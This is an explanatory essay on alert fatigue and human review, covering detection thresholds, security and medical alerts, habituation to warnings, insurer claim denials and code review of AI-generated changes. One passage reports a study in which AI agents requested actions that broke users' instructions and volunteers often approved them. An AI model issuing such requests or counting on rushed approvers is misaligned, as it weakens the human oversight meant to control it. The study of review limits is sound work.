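Signal detection theory gives a rule for deciding whether to stop an item. Let *p* be the chance that the item is bad, before the reviewer looks at it. The evidence then changes the odds. A login from an unfamiliar country, for instance, might be five times likelier if someone has stolen the account than if its owner is travelling. Stopping the item costs something if it is good, and passing it costs something if it is bad. Stopping has the lower expected cost when the evidence is at least this many times likelier for a bad item than for a good one:

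((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a false stop / cost of a miss)

The table shows this threshold when a miss costs 100 times as much as a false stop.

| Share of items that are bad | How many times likelier the evidence must be if the item is bad |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 10 |

Unless there is strong evidence to do otherwise, the reviewer should stop an item when 10% of items are harmful and pass it when only 0.1% are. The reviewer should therefore stop the login from an unfamiliar country in the first case and allow it in the second, although the evidence is identical and a miss is just as harmful.

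For someone reading alerts, *p* is the positive predictive value, since the detector has already removed most of the harmless items. In the example with 9 real alerts and about 100 false ones, *p* is about 8%, so an analyst who dismisses every alert is right about 92% of the time. If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false stop, dismissing every alert does 900 units of harm and escalating every one does about 100. If a miss does only ten times as much harm, dismissing everything is slightly better, at 90 units. Accuracy is therefore a poor test of whether mass dismissal is reasonable, because the answer depends on how harmful a miss is.

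Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, express the same rule as a probability. An analyst should escalate when the probability of an attack exceeds the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a missed attack. If a missed attack is ten times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%.

The rule so far assumes that the reviewer has looked at the evidence, but looking takes time. Checking an item pays only if:

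*p* × catch rate × loss from a miss > cost of checking

Lijo's model of draft checking is a version of this rule in which the reviewer also chooses how long to look. Suppose that a check takes 15 minutes and catches 80% of real attacks. If 8% of alerts are real, checking is worthwhile when the loss from a missed attack is greater than the value of about four hours of work, as it would be for almost any attack. If 0.01% are real, as at the Illinois centre, the loss would have to exceed the value of 3,000 hours of work. At that pace, nine people working an eight-hour day could check fewer than 300 of at least 24,000 alerts, so they would have to choose which ones to read.

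Both rules change when someone other than the analyst bears the loss. Suppose a missed attack would cause 1,000 hours of work for a company and one hour of awkward meetings for the analyst. With 8% of alerts real, a 15-minute check saves the company 64 hours on average but the analyst only four minutes. An analyst who considered only their own time would skip it. Some centres strengthen this incentive by judging analysts on how many alerts they close, a practice Alahmadi and colleagues mention.

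Analysts can also have an incentive to escalate too much. At centres that work for paying clients, analysts worry about fines and looking incompetent if they miss something, while the client bears most of the cost of investigating a false alarm. One engineer told Alahmadi and colleagues that most analysts "are afraid not to raise them to the customer". In the stopping rule, these analysts face almost no penalty for a false stop, so the threshold drops towards zero and they escalate nearly everything. This leaves the client to sort real alerts from false ones, even though it looks like vigilance.

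Weingart, Simchowitz and Padolsky (2009) studied medical alerts that 2,321 Massachusetts clinicians received in the first half of 2006. An expert panel estimated how likely each common type of drug-interaction alert was to prevent harm, and how serious that harm would be. The study estimated that it took 331 alerts to prevent one injury. This figure is rough, because the estimate of 402 total injuries prevented had an interquartile range of 133 to 846. For the same number of alerts, that range gives about 160 to 1,000 alerts per injury prevented.

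Genco, Forster and Flaten (2016) found in *Clinically inconsequential alerts* that prescribers in one emergency department had to view more than 123 unnecessary opioid alerts for each injury prevented.

These ratios differ from positive predictive values because they also reflect how often doctors heed the alerts. An alert that a doctor overrides may prevent nothing even if the danger is real. Weingart and colleagues cite override rates as high as 91%. If that rate applied to the 331 alerts, doctors accepted about 30 of them, and one of those prevented an injury.

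Their cost estimates show that the case for reading an average alert can be weak. The panel's figures imply savings of about $1,000 per injury prevented, or about $3 per alert, which would pay for one minute of a doctor's time at $180 an hour. The savings cover medical bills but not the patient's suffering, so the alerts are worth more than this to patients. But the doctor who spends the minute receives none of these benefits. The alerts also varied widely in value. A tenth of them accounted for 60% of the injuries prevented, or about 55 alerts per injury prevented, compared with about 745 for the rest. Weingart and colleagues concluded that systems should suppress the low-value alerts, which seems right on these numbers.

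### Ranking and silencing alerts

A team that can't read every alert should read those where a check is likely to prevent the most harm. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts under pressure instead skim by the severity label on each alert, rely too much on the tool's own score, or silence whole categories. The review covers 87 core studies of AI methods for sorting alerts, few of which tested a method in a working centre.

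Many centres already use an alternative called risk-based alerting, which scores alerts by what else is happening on the same machine or account. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic might each be unremarkable, but all three on one computer within a day suggest that malware is stealing data. One centre reported that its true positives had risen from 7% to 33%, apparently as a share of alerts, after adopting the method, and another reported 80% fewer alerts.

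Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues ran the first systematic test of risk-based alerting in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026). They scored alerts on severity and on four patterns: many alerts close together, many different kinds close together, rare kinds, and kinds that don't recur on a regular schedule. They then measured the chance that a randomly chosen real alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 for a random order. Across eight datasets, this chance averaged 0.92 with the combined score and 0.72 with severity alone.

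That is a big improvement, but this measure does not reflect how rare attacks are. In a queue of 10 real alerts and 9,990 false ones, about 800 false alerts would rank above the average real one at 0.92, and about 2,800 would at 0.72. An analyst with time for 300 alerts would probably still miss some of the real ones. The data came from one company network with a simulated attack and from four test environments, and no analysts took part. The study shows that ranking can save work, but it did not test Axelsson's question of whether people pay more attention when a larger share of alerts is real.

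Silencing alerts is more drastic than ranking them, because an analyst who adds an exclusion to a detection rule dismisses in advance every later alert that fits the description. A developer does much the same by giving an AI agent standing permission to run a kind of command. Dhananjeyan and U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, traced such exclusions through nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many security teams use. One SigmaHQ rule looks for programs that read the part of Windows memory where passwords can be found. In November 2021 a maintainer added a single line to make the rule ignore taskhostw.exe, a Windows program that had been setting it off.

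Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years, and most of those withdrawn were removed within a year of being added. Dhananjeyan and U suggest that exclusions persist because people usually review a rule when it keeps raising alerts, and an exclusion stops the alerts that would prompt a review.

An old exclusion should stay if the harmless program it covers is still in use, and Dhananjeyan and U accept that each one may have been sensible when someone added it. They looked for signs of neglect by comparing exclusions on rules that were the only ones covering an attack technique with exclusions on rules that had backups. A careful maintainer would presumably revisit the first group sooner, but exclusions lasted equally long in both. Only 71 exclusions were on rules without a backup, so the comparison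 could have missed a moderate difference.

Attackers can also exploit exclusions. Of those that name a file or folder, 64.1% would also cover a malicious program if the attacker gave it a suitable filename, which requires no special access. The study measured changes to shared rules, not how individual companies use them, and a hand check confirmed about 83% of the exclusions its software flagged. Even with these limits, exclusions are clearly much easier to add than to revisit.

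### Why people miss rare targets

The arithmetic of alerts applies to even the most attentive reviewer, but rarity can also make people worse at finding what they are looking for. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a visual search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005) in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half the images and 30% when they appeared in 1%. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and later studies found it in searches for driving hazards, weapons in baggage and signs of cancer in medical images.

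Experts can also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* summarises a study in which Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital screening service's normal workload over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. Evans and colleagues concluded that rarity could contribute substantially to errors in breast cancer screening, though they advised caution about any single study. The later session also differed from screening in that the radiologists were not working through a normal clinical day.

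Detection depends on how rare each kind of target is, as well as on the overall rate of targets. In a game where players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of the items appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found those items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), the paper behind that report, found that detection rose steadily with the logarithm of an item's frequency. This is worrying for anyone who reviews several kinds of threat, because a fairly common type of attack may keep the average catch rate high while reviewers miss nearly all of an unusual one.

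A higher miss rate does not necessarily mean that reviewers are paying less attention. Under the stopping rule, people should demand stronger evidence as bad items become rarer, so those who follow it will miss a larger share of them. Suppose that each item gives off a single signal of danger, that the signals of good and bad items form two equal bell curves, and that the curves' centres are two standard deviations apart. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false stop, a perfectly rational reviewer catches 99% of bad items and stops 58% of good ones when 10% of items are bad. When 0.1% are bad, the same reviewer catches 44% of bad items and stops 1.6% of good ones. The 44% catch rate would look very poor in an audit, even though the reviewer weighed every item correctly.

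People do seem to adjust in this way. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that rarity usually reduces false alarms as well as hits, as a stricter standard of evidence would. Two experiments that Becker and colleagues describe are consistent with this. When researchers asked people which item looked most like the target, instead of whether the target was there, the low-prevalence effect vanished, and people often picked the actual target. When other researchers followed that question with a yes-or-no decision, the effect came back, apparently because people had noticed the right item and then decided against it.

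A stricter standard can't explain every miss. People often miss a rare target because they end the search before looking at it. Stopping early can also be sensible under the rule for whether to check, since searching longer for something that is almost never there has little expected benefit. But people who save a second of their own time may do much greater harm to a patient or an employer.

Other misses look like plain errors. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many were hasty responses, which people corrected when the experiment let them. Someone who immediately takes back an answer wasn't following a rule about the consequences of errors. Haste is probably only part of the explanation, because Becker and colleagues note that forcing people to wait before they respond does not eliminate the effect.

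If people followed the stopping rule, a large enough reward for finding a rare target would cancel out its rarity. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that larger rewards for rare targets helped people find them faster and more accurately, but when reward and frequency conflicted, frequency had more influence. This suggests that people respond too little to the consequences of a miss, although a larger reward might have outweighed frequency.

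*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of a lapse in attention. Sixty people each searched 1,420 displays for a T among Ls, with the T present in either 10% or 50% of displays. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. In most analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect.

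When participants' minds wandered, they were less accurate and took longer to decide that no target was there. If they had been saving effort sensibly, they should have answered faster. Dewis and colleagues did not control when people's minds wandered, so something else, such as tiredness, may have caused both the wandering and the errors. Targets were also far more common in the study than real attacks are in a security queue. Long runs without a target seem likely to be tedious enough to make minds wander, and an analyst at a centre like the one in Illinois could go months without seeing a successful attack.

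## What volume and repetition do to attention

People miss more problems when problems are rare. They may also respond less because they see many warnings, or because they see the same warning repeatedly. "Alert fatigue" covers both volume and repetition, and the right remedy depends on which one applies.

### Three processes under one name

At least three processes can weaken a person's response to warnings. A reviewer with too many items for the time available gives each one less scrutiny than it needs. A reviewer who learns that a particular alert is nearly always useless stops reading it. Through habituation, a reviewer also responds less to anything that keeps reappearing in the same form, useful or not.

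| | Time pressure | Learning | Habituation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response falls when | More items arrive for the same hours | An alert keeps turning out to be useless | The same thing keeps appearing, even if it is always right |
| What it affects | Everything in the queue, including new and serious items | The useless alert and others like it | Whatever looks the same |
| After a break | No change if the queue is as long as before | Little recovery | Partial recovery |
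| What should restore the response | Fewer items or more reviewers | More accurate alerts | A new appearance or longer gaps |

Reviewers who see an alert constantly lose time to it, learn that it tends to be useless, and become habituated to it. Learning to dismiss such an alert can be sensible, but habituation is more dangerous because it also weakens the response to correct warnings. The three effects usually occur together, so a log of overrides seldom shows which one is responsible.

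### Reminders and drug alerts in New York clinics

Ancker and colleagues tracked the six new reminders as part of a larger test of two explanations for alert fatigue. One was overload, which combined heavy or complex work with too many uninformative alerts. The other was desensitisation, their term for habituation. They studied 112 primary care clinicians (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners) at a network of community clinics in and around New York City between January 2010 and June 2013. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, for example to offer a vaccine or a cancer screening, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician got more than 4,000 reminders and about 1,000 drug alerts a year.

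The researchers couldn't judge the usefulness of over a million alerts by hand, so they counted repeats, meaning alerts that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. About a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders and nearly a third of the drug alerts were repeats.

Clinicians accepted roughly a fifth of reminders. A clinician's acceptance rate was 30% lower for each extra reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. These are relative changes, so an acceptance rate of 20% would become 14% with one more reminder per visit. Clinicians who received more reminders per visit than the median accepted 15.8% of them, compared with 26.7% for the others.

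The 30% drop in acceptance with each additional reminder fits time pressure well. Suppose a clinician sees three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. With four reminders, the rate would fall to 14%, or 0.56 per visit, so the extra reminder would not lead to any extra action. This would happen if clinicians had time for only a limited number of actions per visit, but also if the additional reminders were the least useful ones. The data can't separate these explanations.

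Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians with more patients or more visits per year accepted alerts about as often as those with fewer. This is weak evidence against an effect of time pressure, because someone who works five days a week has more visits than someone who works two but not necessarily less time for each. The study had no data on time pressure or interruptions, and Ancker and colleagues thought such gaps had probably hidden real effects.

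Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted reminders more often, by a factor of 1.9 for each additional drug alert. This counts against the idea that all alerts use up the same limited supply of attention, though the researchers suspected that an unmeasured factor was responsible, such as patients who take many drugs and have complicated conditions.

When clinicians overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode 87.9% of its repeats for the same patient, compared with 51.9% when they had first accepted it. This could be learning, since a clinician who has decided that a reminder doesn't apply to a patient has no reason to decide again. It could also be a habit of making the same click.

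For drug alerts, the effects were of similar size but mostly not statistically significant. Clinicians accepted less than 1% of these alerts, which left little room for a further drop (a floor effect). If a physician accepts 0.2% of 1,000 alerts a year, a 30% drop from fatigue would lower the expected number accepted from 2 to 1.4, a difference that chance would easily hide. The weak result therefore doesn't show that doctors were unaffected by repetition, since they may have stopped responding long before the study began.

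Ancker and colleagues also found no general decline for new reminders. Apart from the flu vaccination reminder, two of the six showed a slow rise over six months and then a slow fall, and the other three had no clear pattern. This counts against habituation, but the analysis included only 46 clinicians. The clinics had used the same records system since 2003, so a new reminder in the usual format may have looked familiar on its first day. The researchers also suggested that their clinicians may already have received too many alerts for further exposure to make much difference.

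### Why studies of volume and repetition disagree

Embi and Leonard's *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (2012) found that physicians responded to a smaller share of alerts over time. They randomly assigned 178 physicians to receive an alert when a patient might be eligible for a clinical trial, and recorded their responses for 36 weeks. According to Health Data Management's *Study*, a trade report on the results, physicians responded to about 50% of the alerts at first. The rate fell by 2.7% every two weeks before levelling off, and was still 35% in week 36. (Ancker and colleagues describe the 2.7% fall as weekly, but that would have left the rate at about 19% by week 36.) The share of alerts that led to a referral fell much faster, from about 33% to 9%.

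Habituation predicts this pattern, but two other explanations also fit. Physicians may have already asked their eligible regular patients, leaving fewer people to refer. They may also have learned that most of the patients the alert flagged were unsuitable. Random assignment can't rule out either explanation, because the decline was measured by comparing the same physicians at different times.

Other research has found no link between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians override. Ancker and colleagues cite a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues and a 2014 study by Bryant and colleagues.

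The studies disagree partly because response rates had more room to fall in some than in others. Physicians at first answered half of the trial alerts, so a decline was easy to see, while those in the New York clinics were already dismissing nearly all the drug alerts. Comparisons between hospitals have a different problem, because hospitals with more alerts may also have better or worse ones. A hospital with a few useless alerts can have a higher override rate than one with many good alerts. If learning matters more than volume, a comparison that ignores alert quality could well find no effect of volume.

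A fall in the override rate also doesn't necessarily mean that attention has recovered. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. Suppose pharmacists had overridden 930 of 1,000 alerts. If the hospital removed 500 that they always overrode, they would override 430 of the remaining 500, or 86%, without reading any alert more carefully.

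The clearest evidence for an effect of volume comes from outside prescribing. In a randomised trial by Baseman and colleagues, health workers received public health messages by email, fax or text message. Each additional message per week lowered their odds of remembering a message's content by 41%. Because the trial was randomised, differences between the recipients are unlikely to explain the result, but the trial measured recall rather than whether people act on warnings.

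### Security warnings and consent dialogs

Computer security researchers have isolated habituation better than medical researchers, because they can decide what people see and how often. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanned the brains of 15 people for half an hour a day on five consecutive days. Each day they saw 260 images, 160 of which were security warnings, and rated how serious each warning was. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the rest varied, for example by appearing on a red background or by jiggling.

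Eye tracking showed that people looked at an average of 9.1 points in an image on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Activity in the brain areas that process images also fell as warnings repeated. People recovered some attention overnight, but not enough to offset the decline. The decline was smaller for warnings that changed.

In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020), the brain's response to repeated images kept weakening over six showings. Time pressure can't explain this, because every image stayed on screen for three seconds. Learning is an unlikely explanation too, because none of the warnings turned out to be true or false. To test for tiredness, the study mixed in images that people saw only once. The response to these new images remained stronger, though general tiredness should have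 dulled it as well. Activity also rose in regions that researchers associate with mind wandering.

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues reported in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* that visual processing dropped dramatically after only the second exposure to a warning. It is less clear whether this habituation is stronger for warnings than for other images. An earlier study by Anderson, Vance and colleagues found that it was more severe for warnings than for ordinary software images, while Kirwan and colleagues found that it was similar for both in the brain areas that responded more to warnings. The earlier study concluded that habituation comes from how the brain works rather than from laziness or carelessness.

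A weaker brain response doesn't necessarily lead to worse decisions, since people may need less effort to recognise something familiar. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which 102 students installed apps on their own phones over 15 weekdays. Each day the students chose and ranked three apps from an online store that the researchers secretly ran. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app could do. The researchers had told the students not to install any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data.

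At the start, students rejected 87% of the apps with a forbidden permission. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, and those whose warnings kept changing rejected 76%. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, so they were not overloaded. Of those warnings, 37% listed a forbidden permission, a far higher share of real problems than most security analysts see.

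Some students may have learned that nothing bad happened when they ignored a warning, but both groups could have learned this and the researchers assigned students to them at random, so it doesn't explain the 21-point gap. If the warnings' appearance caused the whole gap, habituation to a fixed design accounts for about two-thirds of the 32 points that the first group lost. The rest could be learning, boredom or habituation to the changing warnings. The experiment is also limited because the analysis left out 32 students who stopped taking part early, and because three weeks is too short to know whether people eventually tune out warnings that change.

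People can also carry a habit from one kind of prompt to another. Böhme and Köpsell (2010, *Trained to accept?*) showed versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it without thinking, even though it offered a real choice. Polite wording and buttons that made clear the choice was voluntary reduced consent. The researchers used response time and visits to the help page to distinguish considered answers from automatic ones. They attributed the effect to years of licence agreements that people must accept before they can continue. People may have learned to accept as much as become habituated, because reading such an agreement rarely changes what they can do about it.

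Someone who approves dozens of routine commands may stop noticing what the prompts contain and miss the one that differs. Vance and colleagues summarise a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people saw a dialog many times in quick succession before its content changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed to a third.

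### Learning first, then habit

Interviews suggest that doctors' judgments about alerts often turn into habit. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026). One described reading an alert the first time, deciding it was irrelevant, and later dismissing it without remembering which drugs it mentioned. The first decision may have been sound, but the doctor then applied it to alerts that could have been about different drugs.

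Some doctors said that they broke the habit after making a mistake or changing role, but that it tended to come back. Others felt no fatigue when they quickly dismissed familiar alerts, and complained instead about alerts that took too much effort to interpret. Newton and colleagues concluded that fatigue is mainly a mental state, which override rates and response times can't capture. Interviews can miss it too, because people may not realize that they have stopped paying attention.

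Of the three processes, habituation has the strongest evidence of reducing attention. Experiments have separated its effect from those of time pressure and alert accuracy, and in the app study it changed what people did as well as where they looked. But in hospitals, learning probably explains more of the overrides. Clinicians treated repeated alerts differently depending on what they had decided the first time, and their responses to new reminders did not generally decline. The doctors who overrode 98.9% of allergy alerts in Birmingham also had good reason to expect the next one to be false. A direct test would change an alert's accuracy while keeping its frequency and appearance the same, and none of these studies did that.

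There is less evidence that workload in general makes people dismiss warnings. But at very high volumes, the time available for each item limits how thoroughly a reviewer can check it, regardless of how workload affects attention.

### How many seconds each item gets

The average time available per item is:

seconds per item = reviewers × hours each × 3,600 / number of items

If the nine staff at the Illinois security centre had tried to read even 24,000 alerts in an eight-hour day, they would have had about 11 seconds for each. This is an upper limit, since staff also have other work, and it doesn't measure how well they use the time. The calculation is still a useful check on any rule that requires human approval, because it needs only a headcount and a log.

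How much time an item needs depends on the decision and on what the reviewer can see. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny requests from an AI agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. With a bare prompt, people took a median of 16 seconds and approved 55% of the unsafe requests. With a full log of what the agent had done, they took 39 seconds and approved 32.5%. With the same facts presented as a statement of the action's consequences, they took 33 seconds and approved 24.2%. At 33 seconds each, one person could decide about 870 requests in an eight-hour day without a break. Beyond that number, the extra evidence would be of little use because the reviewer would not have time to read it.

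The best-known example of reviewers spending very little time on each decision comes from Cigna, an American health insurer. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna process called PxDx. Software checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on a list of those for which Cigna considered the test or treatment necessary. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor, who signed denials in batches without opening the patient's file. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to do 50 at a time.

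At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the two months. Working 40 eight-hour days on nothing else, that doctor would have had about 9.5 seconds for each claim. That is too short to read a medical record, and the reported average was about an eighth of it. An average over batches doesn't show how long a doctor spent on any one claim, but one this low makes many careful reviews unlikely.

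Cigna told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was incorrect to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a July 2023 statement, Cigna Healthcare said that PxDx was simple code matching, not artificial intelligence or an algorithm. It said it used the process for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, only after patients had received them, and that it paid the vast majority of these claims automatically. Denials through PxDx made up less than 1% of all its claims.

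Patients have sued, alleging "superficial rubber-stamping". In *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by both sides, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

If the figure is roughly right, the doctors' attention may not have worn down, because a process that gives a doctor almost nothing to decide would produce the same speed on the first day as on the hundredth. The speed also doesn't show whether the denials were correct. A former executive who helped create PxDx told ProPublica that it let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny. If the software applied the coverage rules correctly, a doctor could sign most denials unread and still be right under those rules. But in one case ProPublica followed,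 an outside doctor read the patient's record and found that the vitamin D test Cigna had refused to cover was medically necessary. The reported figures count only the denials doctors signed, so they don't show how often a doctor refused to sign one.

Incentives can further reduce the time reviewers spend on each item. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled. In a later ProPublica report, a former Cigna doctor described pressure to work quickly on a different kind of case, in which a nurse had already drafted the denial. She said doctors who paused to think about a case would fall behind. Cigna replied that it does not allow its doctors to "rubber stamp" a nurse's recommendation and expects thorough, independent reviews.

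In the PxDx lawsuit, the judge dismissed one of the patients' three claims and allowed some of the patients to proceed with the other two. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and the court had set the trial for 30 November 2027, according to *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed that month.

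## Code review as the number of changes grows

Software teams also require people to approve code changes, and AI coding tools have sharply increased the number of changes to approve. Code review tools record every review, so researchers can follow the same reviewers as their queues grow.

A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code that its author submits for review before it is merged into the main version. The author or a software tool chooses one or more reviewers, usually colleagues who know that part of the code. In open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to change, the reviewers are mostly the maintainers who run the project. Reviewers read the changed lines, comment and ask for revisions until someone approves the change and merges it. A silent approval is an approval given without any comment.

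Code review has purposes besides finding defects. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, list improving the code, spreading knowledge, keeping the team aware of changes and sharing ownership. Approval also assigns responsibility, because it records that a second person accepted the change. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, quote a practitioner who wrote, "When no human has deeply reviewed the logic, nobody owns it". A team that reviews less can therefore lose some of these benefits even if its defects don't increase.

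Reviews were often brief long before AI agents wrote code. Lighter review through software tools had already replaced structured inspection meetings with assigned roles. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) cites research at Microsoft and in open-source projects finding that developers spend 10 to 15% of their working hours reviewing code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites research at Google finding that larger changes attract more attention. At the company studied in that paper, people used to review 89% of pull requests but approved about half of all pull requests silently. Nine in ten of those that drew a human comment were finished within about 63 hours of the first saved change. On GitHub, about 14% of human-written pull requests merge without any human review, a share that Agarwal and colleagues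 found to be steady. Silent or missing reviews alone therefore don't show that AI has changed anything.

### Which security defects reviewers catch

Chromium OS, the open-source project behind the operating system on Google's Chromebooks, requires several people to approve each change. Paul and colleagues searched 404,878 of its reviews from 2011 to 2019 for comments about security and confirmed 516 in which someone had caught a security defect. They also traced security defects discovered later back to the changes that introduced them, and identified 374 reviews that had let one through. This case-control design can show how the two groups of reviews differ, but not how often reviewers catch defects, because the researchers gathered the groups separately.

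Reviewers did best with defects visible in a few lines. They caught all 53 uses of functions known to be dangerous and 109 of 122 mistakes in coordinating parts of a program that run at the same time. They missed 72 of 81 failures to check input and 62 of 65 uses of a resource after the program had released it. Spotting these usually requires running the code or understanding much more of it. The way the defects were collected may exaggerate the contrast. The caught defects came from a search of reviewers' comments for words such as "race" and "strcpy" (a dangerous function). The missed ones came from a list of security bugs, and people seldom file a bug report about a dangerous function that has caused no trouble.

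The odds of catching a defect fell by about a quarter with each additional directory a change touched. They were 4.55 times as high for bug fixes, perhaps because reviewers were already looking for problems. The number of reviewers made no significant difference. Longer reviews caught more defects, but finding a defect also lengthens a review because the author has to fix it.

Paul and colleagues found that people who had done more reviews were less likely to catch a defect, which matters most for teams with growing queues. They suggest "review fatigue" as one explanation. Busy reviewers may also have less time for each change, or ordinary reviewing may not teach people to recognise security problems. Reviewers who were familiar with the file were more likely to catch the defect, so knowing the code seems to help more than practice at reviewing.

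### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within 12 months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. He and his colleagues studied 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026, using 196,212 pull requests and the logs of two AI coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

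The researchers estimated how much of this increase came from AI with a staggered difference-in-differences design. It compares each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracts the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use did not change. In simplified form:

log(pull requests in a month) = developer's usual level + month effect + β × (1 if the developer used AI that month, otherwise 0)

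The estimate of β was 0.20, or about 22% more pull requests. This figure averages short and long use, and a separate analysis found that output roughly doubled after nine months. Developers chose when to start, so something else that changed at the same time could explain part of the gain. Two stricter versions of the method gave smaller estimates (0.13 and 0.16) that were not significant at the 5% level.

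The figures on review have no such comparison behind them, because they describe the whole company over time.

| | Before the surge | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with only silent approval | about 50% | about 50% |
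| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Each reviewer's load doubled. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests, so the number that drew a human comment still rose by about two-thirds, roughly in step with the number of reviewers. The number with no human review rose about ninefold.

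This looks more like time pressure than habituation. If the load per reviewer doubles while working hours stay the same, the average time for each change halves. Reviewers seem to have kept up a fixed amount of commenting and passed the rest, much as clinicians in New York acted on no more reminders when they received more. If reviewers had become habituated, the number of reviews with comments would probably have fallen too. Reviewers apparently could not speed up. Among pull requests that drew a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 114 hours at the worst point and still took at least 73 hours in 2026. The company kept pace by sending a smaller share of changes through this kind of review.

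These figures are a limited measure of scrutiny. A reviewer may read a change closely and have nothing to say, and there is no record of reading time. Some of the fall in human review came from the company's decision, late in the study, to begin routing changes through automated review and approval. The company also gave its developers AI tools without spending limits, so other firms may see a smaller surge.

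### Why reverts stayed flat

If reviewers were letting more bad changes through, developers should have had to make more reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones. At the usage levels of April 2026, reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 and pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.8, so reverts became a slightly smaller share of all pull requests.

The researchers also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written changes soon after merging them. Within seven days, developers with AI-labelled changes were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix to the same repository than developers with other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, which suggests that they were busier overall. Chance could easily explain the remaining difference of about half a point.

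It is plausible that the lost comments had caught few serious defects, since reviewers already approved half of all changes silently and comment on much besides defects. But the revert rate would hardly have moved even if the comments had been fairly useful. Suppose that reviewers who comment catch 30% of the defects that would otherwise lead to a revert, and that silent approvals catch none. When the share of changes with a human comment falls from 39% to 21%, the revert rate rises by only 6%. If commenting reviewers caught every such defect, it would rise by about 30%. A flat rate therefore counts against human comments having caught most bad changes, but they may still have caught a good many. Because there are three times as many changes, a flat rate also means three times as many bad ones.

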